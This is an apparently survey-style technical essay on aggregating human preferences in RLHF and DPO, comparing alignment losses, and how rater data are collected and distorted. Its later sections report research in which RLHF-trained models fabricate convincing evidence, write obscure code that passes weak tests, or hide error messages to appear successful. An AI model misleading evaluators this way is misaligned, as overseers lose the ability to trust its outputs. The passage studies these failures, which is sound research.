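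With more responses to choose from, Borda counts favour answers that many people find acceptable. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average reward, but DPO ranks medium first. The effect on the policy is small because medium wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative. DPO's main failure here is that it barely favours any length, whereas a policy based on average reward would avoid medium.

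Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies of a response can also change a Borda ranking. In the 2/3 cycle, all three responses have a count of 50%. If a model also produces a paraphrase of c, the count for b rises to 54% and the count for a falls to 46%, even though nobody's opinion of a or b has changed. This happens because b usually beats both versions of c, while a usually loses to both.

Developers sometimes collect several labels for a pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. This corrects the ranking in the earlier example, where a typo made DPO rank B below C although a narrow majority preferred B. But it discards the size of each majority, and in the grant example it removes the minority's labels.

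### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad such outcomes can get. They assume that each user has a utility u between 0 and 1 for each response and chooses a over b with probability σ(k · (u(a) − u(b))), with the same k for everyone. For any population of users, the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve can be divided by the average utility of the policy the method finds. The method's distortion is this ratio in the worst possible population, so a distortion of 1 means that the method always does as well as the best allowed policy.

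With one anonymous comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

even with unlimited users and a large set of responses. If a user picks a perfect response over a worthless one 99% of the time, k is 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. To see why, suppose 1% of users give response a a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The other 99% give a nothing and every other response a utility of about 0.0043. At k = 4.6, these preferences balance, so every pair splits evenly and the data cannot distinguish a from the rest. Yet its average utility is 2.34 times that of any other response.

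*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this limit by looking for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of every other allowed policy, rather than by fitting a score. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium, and without a constraint on distance from the reference, choosing it is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. In the 2/3 cycle, the policy gives each response a third of the time, and in the population with a consistent 70% majority, it always gives *a*.

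The table shows how distortion grows when k is large.

| Method | Policy free to move anywhere | Policy limited to a KL distance from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most of order k² | At least exponential in k |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |

RLHF and DPO share a row because the analysis assumes an unrestricted policy class. If the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, the distortion of both methods has no upper bound, even for a fixed k.

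The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference policy. Suppose k = 4.6 and 96% of users assign a utility of 1 to c, 0.22 to a and 0 to b, while the other 4% assign 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. The average utility of a is 0.21 and that of b is 0.04. Against c, however, b wins 4.9% of comparisons and a wins 4.6%. If c appears 200 times as often as either a or b, the comparisons with c dominate the fit, and b gets a higher reward than a. Suppose also that the reference policy almost never produces c, and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from shifting towards it. That leaves a and b, and RLHF selects b. Nash learning selects a, because it uses the direct comparison between a and b, which a wins 70% of the time.

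The harm in that example depends on raters mostly comparing responses that the policy will rarely give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Nash learning also needs an accurate estimate of how often a beats b, but raters seldom see that pair. Nash learning's guarantee for finite data weakens as the rarest response becomes rarer.

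A low worst-case distortion doesn't ensure a good result for minorities. On the 0-to-1 scale, the grant example has k = 8, with average utilities of 0.2 for the grant answer and 0.1 for the other. Nash learning without a reference policy follows the majority and always gives the other answer, so its distortion is 2, well within its guarantee of 4. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects instead that planning against the worst possible opponent is too pessimistic for training a language model. It proposes a Markov chain method that also keeps the pairwise preferences instead of reducing them to a score.

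### Guarantees for each group

A chatbot that knows something about its users can adapt its policy to them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to a list of groups that may overlap, such as parents and people over 60, by learning one policy that depends on a user's groups. As data accumulate, the policy's distortion within every group, measured against the best single policy for that group, approaches the bound above. If a group's members share a favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

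They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. They gave the learner one simulated comparison per person and evaluated the result using other people's ratings. In a second test, a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a science question. The table gives the distortion for the worst-off group, averaged over runs.

| Policy | Coffee | Science answers |
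| --- | --- | --- |
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| No training, all options equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, Nash learning raised average utility for the whole population but left the worst-off group further behind than no training did. The groupwise method had an advantage in these runs because it could choose which pairs to ask about. In another coffee test with k = 4, both methods used randomly chosen pairs, and the groupwise method still led by 1.11 to 1.27. Brodkey and colleagues chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data, so groups that a developer picks without seeing any data may gain less.

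### What the remedies must collect

Anonymous labels do not determine average reward. In the grant example, 41.5% of labels favour the grant answer. A population in which everyone prefers the other answer by a gap of 0.34 would produce the same labels, but in that population, unlike in the grant example, the other answer is better on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous choice curve once there are two types of user. A remedy must therefore collect more information or aim for something other than the average.

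| Remedy | Extra data | What it relies on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A distribution of scores for each response | None | Disagreement showing up as a wide spread |
| A set of policies instead of one | None | Accurate labels, and a later choice among the policies |
| DPO with a variance correction | Two labels from the same person | Small differences between people |
| DPO on unanimous panels | A label from every type of user for each pair | Bradley-Terry within each type, and almost no slips |
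| Averaging a reward model for each type | Each rater's type | Rewards on a common scale |
| Groupwise learning | Group membership in training and in use | Bradley-Terry with the same k for everyone |

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a separate distribution of scores for each response. They trained on Anthropic's HH data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without being given information about it. Penalising responses with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). But Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that separate distributions cannot show whether the same people lose every time, which matters when a system makes a series of decisions.

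The variance correction relies on the correlation between one person's labels. In the earlier example, where half the raters choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 10% of the time, a random rater asked twice chooses A both times in 41% of cases, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much reward gaps vary between people, and adjust DPO's predicted probability accordingly. The adjustment is an approximation meant for cases where this variation is small. In the grant example, the average gap alone predicts that 69% of labels favour the grant answer, and the corrected formula predicts 16%. The true figure is 41.5%, so the corrected prediction's error is almost as large as the original one, in the opposite direction.

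Using only unanimous panels avoids the approximation. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that a unanimous panel chose a rather than b are the product of its members' individual odds, so the log of the panel's odds is the sum of their reward gaps. For four higher-income students and one lower-income student, the sum is −4 + 8 = 4, which correctly favours the grant answer by 55 to 1. But such a panel is unanimous only about once in 190 times. If 1% of labels are slips, the odds fall below 2 to 1, because most unanimous votes against the grant answer then include a slip by the lower-income student.

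Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for a loss that trains the policy directly. With more than three types of user, any such loss that converges to the right policy must ignore every panel whose members disagree. They tested the unanimous loss on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy's implicit reward agreed with the average reward on 71.7% of test pairs, against 67.4% for ordinary DPO. To build the training data, they redrew the simulated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which would be too expensive with real raters.

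Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging them uses all the labels, but it requires a common scale. Bradley-Terry measures each person's reward in units of that person's own consistency, so someone who chooses more decisively appears to have larger reward gaps and counts for more in the average, even if they care no more about the outcome. Gölz and colleagues get a common scale by assuming the same k for everyone.

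Maximising average reward is a choice, which Shirali and colleagues defend on the ground that labels determine only the gaps between rewards. Adding a constant to all of one person's rewards leaves that person's labels unchanged but can change who counts as worst off, so comparisons alone cannot determine what a rule that protects the worst-off person would choose. They add that a policymaker might still give disadvantaged people more weight. The developer would have to set those weights, because comparison data do not contain them.

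## How many of the proposed losses are different

Each remedy for pooled judgements adds another method to an already long list. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) implements 51 post-training algorithms, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) has since added a variant of SimPO. Some of these methods may differ only in their names or settings. Researchers studying word embeddings faced a similar problem a decade earlier.

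### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Older methods counted how often words occurred near each other and compressed the table of counts. Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, instead trains vectors to distinguish real pairs of neighbouring words from random pairs. It performed better than the older methods in early comparisons.

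Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out what this training aims for. Let x be the product of the vectors for a word w and a neighbour c. The part of the objective that involves this pair is

N(w, c) · log σ(x) + k · [N(w) · N(c)/N] · log σ(−x)

where N(w, c) is the number of times the pair occurs, N(w) and N(c) are the numbers of pairs containing each word, N is the total number of pairs, and k is the number of random pairs per real one. This is logistic regression again, and the best x is

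log[N(w, c) · N / (N(w) · N(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which older methods already computed from their counts. If two words occur together 40 times and would be expected to do so twice by chance, their PMI is ln 20, or about 3.0. Word2vec was therefore compressing a table of PMI values without explicitly building it.

The result requires vectors long enough to give every pair its own x. Shorter vectors cannot fit every pair exactly, so word2vec fits frequent pairs more closely than rare ones. Similarly, DPO with a limited policy class fits most closely the pairs that raters compare most often.

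Word2vec did better than the older methods even though their targets were so similar. *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings* (Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, 2015) traced much of this advantage to design choices in word2vec's code and applied them to the older methods. For example, word2vec raises word frequencies to the power 0.75 when it draws random pairs. The same exponent works in the PMI formula, where it reduces a bias toward rare words.

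Levy and colleagues built 672 sets of vectors and tested them on eight datasets. A prominent 2014 comparison had used word2vec's recommended settings but left the equivalent settings off for the older methods. It had also used the textbook version of singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to compress a table, which in Levy and colleagues' tests lowered SVD's average correlation with human ratings of word similarity from 0.61 to 0.55. When they tuned every method on separate data, word2vec and SVD both averaged 0.63.

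One gap remained on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", where word2vec got 64% right and the best count-based method got 54%. Levy and Goldberg had suspected that word2vec's extra weight on frequent pairs helps with analogies. If so, the condition about vector length matters in practice, because the weighting only has an effect when the vectors are too short.

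### Reducing losses to a standard form

Gaikwad (2026), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, tries to settle such questions for alignment losses by algebra. The method, Opal, starts from the difference between two responses' scores and builds each loss from three operations:

- *Add* changes the margin by a term for each response, such as its log-probability under the reference policy.
- *Reweight* multiplies the margin by a number.
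- *Link* applies a function to the margin, such as DPO's logistic loss.

Opal calls a loss reducible if it meets three conditions. Each added term must be a difference between the scores of two individual responses, so that the margins around any three responses sum to zero. The weight may depend on the prompt but not on the pair. The link must either always rise or always fall as the margin grows. Every reducible loss has a standard form, and Gaikwad counts two losses as equivalent if their standard forms match.

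Of the 33 methods that Gaikwad analyses, 25 reduce to 14 different standard forms. Ten of these methods, including DPO, cDPO, rDPO and several derived from game theory, share one form. Opal labels the other eight methods irreducible, but three of them, including RLHF with PPO, are outside its scope because they have no single margin between whole responses.

The remaining five, including KTO, violate the condition on weights. Gaikwad's main example is GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind DeepSeek R1. GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. After this normalization, rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 differ by 2 if they are the whole group, but by only about 0.9 if the group also contains rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. This is a real difference from DPO. However, GRPO also weights single responses instead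 of fitting margins, so it arguably lies outside Opal's scope too.

Opal's classification of cDPO as reducible is harder to accept. If all the labels for a pair agree and cDPO assumes that 10% of labels are wrong, its loss is lowest at a margin of ln 9, or about 2.20, while DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows. With two responses, an even reference policy and β = 1, cDPO's policy settles at a 90% probability for the preferred response, while DPO's approaches 100%. Beyond ln 9, increasing the margin raises cDPO's loss but lowers DPO's, although Gaikwad states that equivalent losses always push in the same direction. cDPO's loss also violates the condition on links because it falls and then rises. IPO's squared loss violates the condition for the same reason, and Opal classifies it as reducible too.

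Opal seems to use two definitions of sameness, because it groups cDPO with DPO but puts IPO in a separate class. If two losses are the same whenever they rank responses alike, cDPO belongs with DPO, but so does IPO, since it uses the same log-ratios. If the link also has to match, both IPO and cDPO differ from DPO.

Opal also gives SimPO the same form as odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), a 2024 method that trains in one stage without a reference policy. ORPO's loss for a pair is

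−log p_w − λ · log σ(log[p_w/(1 − p_w)] − log[p_l/(1 − p_l)])

where p_w and p_l are the geometric means of the winner's and loser's token probabilities, and λ is a positive number that the user sets. The first term imitates the winner and the second compares log-odds. SimPO compares log p instead, so the two scores always rank responses alike. They do not space them alike, however. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 or from 0.45 to 0.9 adds 0.69 to log p in both cases, but it adds 1.10 to the log-odds in the first case and 2.40 in the second.

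Nash-MD, which also belongs to DPO's class, is an algorithm for Nash learning. Nash learning does not fit a score, so it can choose a different response than RLHF would from the same judgements.

A unifying framework can hide assumptions as well as expose them. cDPO differs from DPO only in what it assumes about wrong labels, and a reader of Opal's table would conclude that this assumption makes no difference.

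### Sorting by design choice or by divergence

Other frameworks classify losses without claiming that they are equivalent. Raheja and Pochhi sort them by three choices: the model of preferences, the way the policy stays near the reference, and whether training uses fixed or fresh data. They also say that KTO, SimPO, ORPO and GRPO are special cases of their general loss, but their theorem covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF. KTO, for example, learns from single responses, while the formula takes pairs of responses. RainbowPO, as Gaikwad describes it, sorts DPO variants by seven choices. One is label smoothing, which cDPO uses, so this scheme keeps the distinction that Opal loses.

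Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, extend a framework from 2025 that classifies losses by the divergence they estimate. It treats the winning responses as samples from one source and the losing responses as samples from another. With r for the implicit reward, the general loss is

−E₊[g(r)] + E₋[f*(g(r))]

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over winners and losers, f defines an f-divergence, g is an increasing function, and f*(v) is the largest value of t · v − f(t) over all t. The lowest possible loss is minus the divergence between winners and losers.

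The table applies this formula to four of Haldar and colleagues' choices of f and g, leaving out constants. The last column gives the fitted reward for a response that is four times as common among winners as among losers.

| Divergence | Loss on a winner | Loss on a loser | Fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen-Shannon | −log σ(r) | −log σ(−r) | 1.39 |
| Hellinger | exp(−r) | exp(r) | 0.69 |
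| Pearson chi-squared | −r | r + r²/4 | 6 |
| Total variation | −σ(r)/2 | σ(r)/2 | unlimited |

The first row is logistic regression and the second is AdaBoost's exponential loss. The loss in the last row has the same shape as KTO's and also pushes any majority toward certainty.

In every row, each response enters the loss separately, so the formula assumes that it doesn't matter which loser a winner was compared with. This can reverse a ranking. Suppose raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, but the data contain only 10 comparisons of A with B. Another 100 compare A with an excellent response, which wins 70 times, and 100 compare B with a poor response, which loses 90 times. A then has 38 wins and 72 losses, and B has 92 wins and 18 losses. The Jensen-Shannon loss gives A a reward of −0.64 and B a reward of 1.63. DPO, which compares responses within pairs, correctly puts A ahead by ln 4.

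Haldar and colleagues apply the same idea to reinforcement learning by treating responses with above-average reward as winners and the rest as losers. These two groups never overlap, so the divergence between them is always at its maximum. The interpretation therefore explains little here, though the new losses did outperform GRPO in mathematics.

### Comparing losses after similar tuning

The distinction between scoring responses separately and comparing them in pairs also held up best in a large experiment. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight losses. Four of them, DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, are pairwise, meaning that they depend on the difference between two scores. The paper classes the other four, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT, as pointwise because they also push each response's own score up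 or down.

To compare the losses fairly, Gorbatovski and colleagues first had to change two of them, ORPO and ASFT, which normally combine imitation and preference learning in one stage and have no β. They moved the imitation into a separate first stage, as in DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised ORPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 14.8% to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO. In a second set-up, multiplying the log-odds by a tunable β added another 3.5 points. Much of the gap between ORPO and DPO therefore came from the training procedure around the loss.

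They then tried at least six values of β for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and reported each loss's best result. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard for Llama 3.1 8B after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model's win rate was 2.6%.

| Pairwise loss | Win rate | Pointwise loss | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
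| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one, with Mistral 7B as well. Eight losses can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so a separation this clean in the predicted direction would happen by chance once in 70 times. ORPO and ASFT make the cleanest comparison because they use the same log-odds and differ only in whether they compare those log-odds within a pair. Using log-odds instead of DPO's log-ratio made no consistent difference.

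Pairwise losses did not have an advantage in every test. On summarisation, all eight losses won between 87% and 93% of comparisons, and on UltraFeedback with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the results were too close to rank the losses. In mathematics, pairwise losses led with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model but not with a 7-billion-parameter one.

The tuning was not perfectly equal either. On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO was tested at only one learning rate, and DPO and IPO did best at the highest rate tried, so a higher one might have improved them. But both limits put pairwise losses at a disadvantage, so the limits can't explain why those losses did better.

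Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste a model's capacity on moving the average score for each prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking. Yet PRO, which penalises each response's own implicit reward, did better than DPO on some benchmarks. Cal-DPO also controls each response's own score, but it did worse than DPO here. The two results are compatible because the target log-ratios in Cal-DPO's best setting were about ±1,700, whereas PRO's loss for a single label is lowest at about ±8.

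### Twenty variants without separate tuning

Li compared DPO with 19 variants on Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Li ran each loss five times, training on pairs of the model's own solutions to school mathematics problems. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO significantly worse. Li puts the effect of the loss function at about one percentage point and recommends plain DPO.

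The experiment supports a weaker conclusion. DPO averaged 49.8%, while ORPO averaged 53.9% and cDPO 50.7%. Given five runs per loss and DPO's variation between runs, a variant would need to lead by about six points to be significant, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of four points. Li also reports that for 12 of the 20 losses, the final training loss was identical in all five runs because a software fault had fixed the order of the data, so it is unclear how independent the runs were.

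SimPO scored 11.5 points below DPO, and its settings may be why. Li says that each variant used its published defaults, but the configuration lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO. With these values, a pair keeps more than half its maximum weight until the winner's tokens are on average about 150 times as likely as the loser's. On Llama 3.1 8B, Gorbatovski and colleagues used β = 1 and γ = 0.5, which lowers that ratio to 1.6.

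But the same SimPO settings gave the best result at 7 billion parameters, 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Part of this reversal arises because the scoring accepts only answers in the expected format, and SimPO's answers at that size were especially well formatted. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs but, as Li points out, at only one model size, so they could not have seen such a reversal.

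### Why so many losses seem to improve on DPO

Uneven tuning can explain some reported improvements. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, the best β for DPO ranged from 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.1 on Qwen 2.5 7B. Researchers who tune their own loss but leave DPO at the usual 0.1 can report a gain that comes from β. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, 2026) confirmed that DPO depends strongly on β and the learning rate by training models of several sizes on a dense grid of settings. The settings with the lowest validation loss often did not have the best benchmark scores, so even researchers who tune DPO by validation loss may underestimate its performance.

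Tuning varies between papers. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched seven values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, then tuned the learning rate. In one test of HyPO against DPO, Yuan and colleagues gave both methods identical settings from an existing DPO recipe. This isolates the change in the loss, but it isn't equal tuning, because two losses can work best at different settings, and these settings probably favoured DPO.

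Even with fair tuning, chance and selective publication could still make some losses look like improvements. Suppose 20 new losses are all as good as DPO, and each team runs its own once. With a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, as Li found for DPO, the luckiest loss would score about 4 points above its true average. Li draws a parallel with generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator. A 2018 study by Lucic and colleagues found that most variants of these networks did no better than the original under equal conditions.

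How much publication incentives contribute is conjecture. Reviewers probably find a new loss with a higher score more interesting than evidence that someone tuned an old one badly, and researchers probably work harder on their own method than on its rivals. But neither Li nor Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much the inventors of each loss tuned DPO, or how many losses went unpublished because they failed to beat it.

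A new loss can also be useful because it is easier to tune, even if its best score is no higher. *ξ-DPO* replaces SimPO's two settings with one that developers can calculate from the gaps in reward before training. If that works as well on other models and datasets, developers would avoid most of a search like Gorbatovski and colleagues', which took about 651 GPU-days in total.

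## How feedback is collected

The experiments that compared losses all started from finished datasets. To build such a dataset, someone chooses pairs of responses, a rater compares each pair, and a developer decides which of the rater's answers to keep. The unifying frameworks take the resulting data as given. Pukdee and colleagues do this deliberately, starting from the distribution of recorded comparisons. They therefore recover the preferences in the recorded data, which may differ from the raters' own preferences.

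### Ties, skipped items and filtered pairs

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) gave two conditions under which an analyst using a likelihood method, such as fitting DPO, may ignore the process that makes data missing. The data must be *missing at random*, meaning that, given everything recorded, the chance that a value is missing does not depend on the value itself. The parameters of the process must also be distinct from the ones the analyst wants to estimate. These are the weakest general conditions that guarantee correct inferences.

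When a rater skips a pair, its preference label is missing. If raters skip pairs because the responses are long, the labels are missing at random, since the lengths are recorded. These skips change only how often each pair appears in the data, which matters if the policy class is limited. If raters skip a pair because they can't decide, the label may not be missing at random, because the impression that made them skip might also have determined their label.

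Two older models of ties show how much this matters. In Rao and Kupper's 1967 model, a rater perceives the reward gap plus logistic noise, and calls a tie if the result is within a threshold of zero. With a threshold of ln 3, equally good responses tie half the time. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the rater chooses A 47.5% of the time, chooses B 10.9% of the time, and calls a tie 41.5% of the time. In Davidson's 1970 model, which follows Luce's choice axiom, the odds of A over B among decided cases depend only on the reward gap. The table shows the gap that Bradley-Terry fits when the true gap is 1 and equally good responses tie half the time.

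| What happens to close calls | Fitted gap, Rao-Kupper | Fitted gap, Davidson |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer discards them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| The rater must choose and tosses a coin | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| The rater must choose and follows a slight leaning | 1.00 | not specified |

Under Rao-Kupper, a rater whose impression favours B calls a tie 59% of the time, compared with 35% for one whose impression favours A. The discarded cases therefore lean towards B more than the recorded ones do. This violates Rubin's first condition, and the fitted gap is almost 50% larger than the true one. Under Davidson, discarding ties does not distort the fitted gap. It is hard to tell the two models apart from the decided labels alone, because three responses spaced 1 apart would give a cycle sum of only 0.14 under Rao-Kupper and zero under Davidson.

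*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) analyses the case in the second row. It proves that every gap shrinks when undecided raters are forced to choose and do so at random, and it proposes a correction. Forcing a choice and discarding ties can thus bias the estimate in opposite directions, and the right correction depends on what undecided raters do.

Ties are common in real data. In Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes. The rate was 21.1% for pairs whose decided votes were within ten percentage points of an even split. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model, instead of dropping ties, lowered the winning model's share at the tenth percentile from 63.3% to 60.5%.

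Developers have a practical reason to discard near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) notes that Llama 3's developers removed pairs with similar responses before applying DPO. When Chen and colleagues added near-ties to DPO's training data for translation and summarisation, still labelling one response the winner, performance fell at almost every distance from the reference policy. Losses based on Rao-Kupper or Davidson could use the same pairs, labelled as ties, without that drop in performance.

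Ties also carry information that clear wins lack. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) build ties by changing a feature such as length while keeping the content roughly the same, and label each version the winner equally often. The average DPO loss on such a pair is exactly the regulariser that Guo and colleagues separated out of DPO's loss, but here it teaches the model that extra length has no value by itself. Adding more ordinary comparisons doesn't teach this if their winners also tend to be longer.

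Filtering can violate Rubin's condition more severely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that kept about 5 million pairs. Each pair's label had to agree with a reward model trained on human-verified data, and with either AI judges or the best current reward model. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and the filter's models do too. The filter then deletes every label for B, so the preference looks unanimous. This may remove many mistakes, but it also removes the evidence needed to tell a weak preference from a strong one.

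A framework can represent discarded pairs and ties by modelling both the label and the chance that it is kept. To fit such a model, developers would need to save the discarded pairs and record why each was deleted. They would also need to offer raters a tie button and sometimes ask those who press it which response they lean towards.

### Whether raters can judge what they see

Even a complete dataset can mislead if raters mistake bad answers for good ones. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes more common. One 7-billion-parameter model answered two-option questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They had three minutes per answer and ten per program, and were paid more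 for correct judgements.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, from judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from the two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any row. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less, so the problem came from the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

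The evaluators found the reading task very hard. Even before RLHF, they misjudged about 42% of answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The programming reward was a stand-in for human judgement, though it correlated with evaluators' verdicts almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63). The results therefore apply most clearly to raters who lack the time to check answers.

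Corrections such as rDPO can't fix this kind of error because they assume that fewer than half of labels are wrong and that all pairs are equally likely to be mislabeled. Here, people accepted most of the wrong reading answers after the model was trained. FA-DPO lets the error rate vary with features of the responses, but it would need a feature that separates persuasive answers from correct ones. Developers could learn such a feature from a sample of outputs that experts had checked without a time limit.

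Raters may also see only part of what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one −1, and a rater who sees no error message thinks there is an 80% chance that the installation succeeded. To the rater, a hidden failure then looks worth 0.6 and a visible one −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rater prefers the hidden failure 83% of the time, although both outcomes are equally bad.

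Such labels can fit Bradley-Terry perfectly, because each screen has a single score, the average reward the rater expects after seeing it. A cycle sum of zero therefore doesn't show that the scores measure what happened. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine the screen, and RLHF's optimal policy is worse than the best possible one, then RLHF's policy must make raters overestimate its results more than the best policy would, sacrifice real value to make a good impression, or both.

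The formula for reward-rational choice can represent this situation by using the rater's beliefs to link the screen to the events. If those beliefs are known, the labels sometimes identify the true reward and sometimes leave several rewards possible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests training the reward model only on what the rater saw when the reward model is no better than the rater at interpreting the screen. This is simpler, but it requires a record of the screen. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) gives raters two parameters, one for how deliberate their choices are and one for how well they know the true reward. A confident but misinformed rater gives consistent labels for the wrong reward, so repeating the question would not expose the mistake.

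### Whether preferences exist before the question

All the frameworks treat a label as a record of a preference the rater already had. Survey researchers have doubted this since the 1960s, when Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question at different times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar inconsistency in two datasets of ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM (chatbot conversations) and PluriHarms (harm ratings). When one person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

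These figures don't translate directly into error rates for comparisons. Someone who uses a rating scale erratically may still choose consistently between two answers shown side by side, and the PluriHarms analysis used only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They interpret this as a bias in unstable judgements, but part of it may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

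Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a random utility model can describe. They object to treating answers the same way when there is no preference behind them, or when they follow the wording or order of presentation. Answers with no preference behind them do little damage when each pair has many labels, because they split evenly, but with one label per pair, DPO learns from an arbitrary winner. When answers follow the wording or order, more labels only teach the model that effect more precisely.

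Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly raters hold the preferences they report. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants missed the swap 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. This suggests that many of the choices were weakly held. It does not mean that 91% of labels are wrong, since each person had already chosen before the swap and the explanation page did not show the two responses together.

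Standard checks can miss the damage from unstable labels. When Wu reversed a random 10% of the labels in Anthropic's HH data, a small reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average margin halved when 16% of labels were reversed, and a larger model's halved at 33%. These results roughly agree with the flip model, which predicts that small gaps halve when 25% of labels are reversed. Reversing 30% of labels did far more harm when Wu chose the pairs with the smallest margins instead of random ones. Real raters are probably least stable on these small-margin pairs.

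Asking people for a preference can also change it. Wu cites experiments in which people chose a face, defended a different one without noticing the swap, and then favoured that face in later choices. In other experiments, reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed people's judgements deliberately, using practice pairs with feedback. It taught them to judge behaviour either by the reward it collected or by how far it fell short of the best available course, and these two rules can give opposite labels for the same pair.

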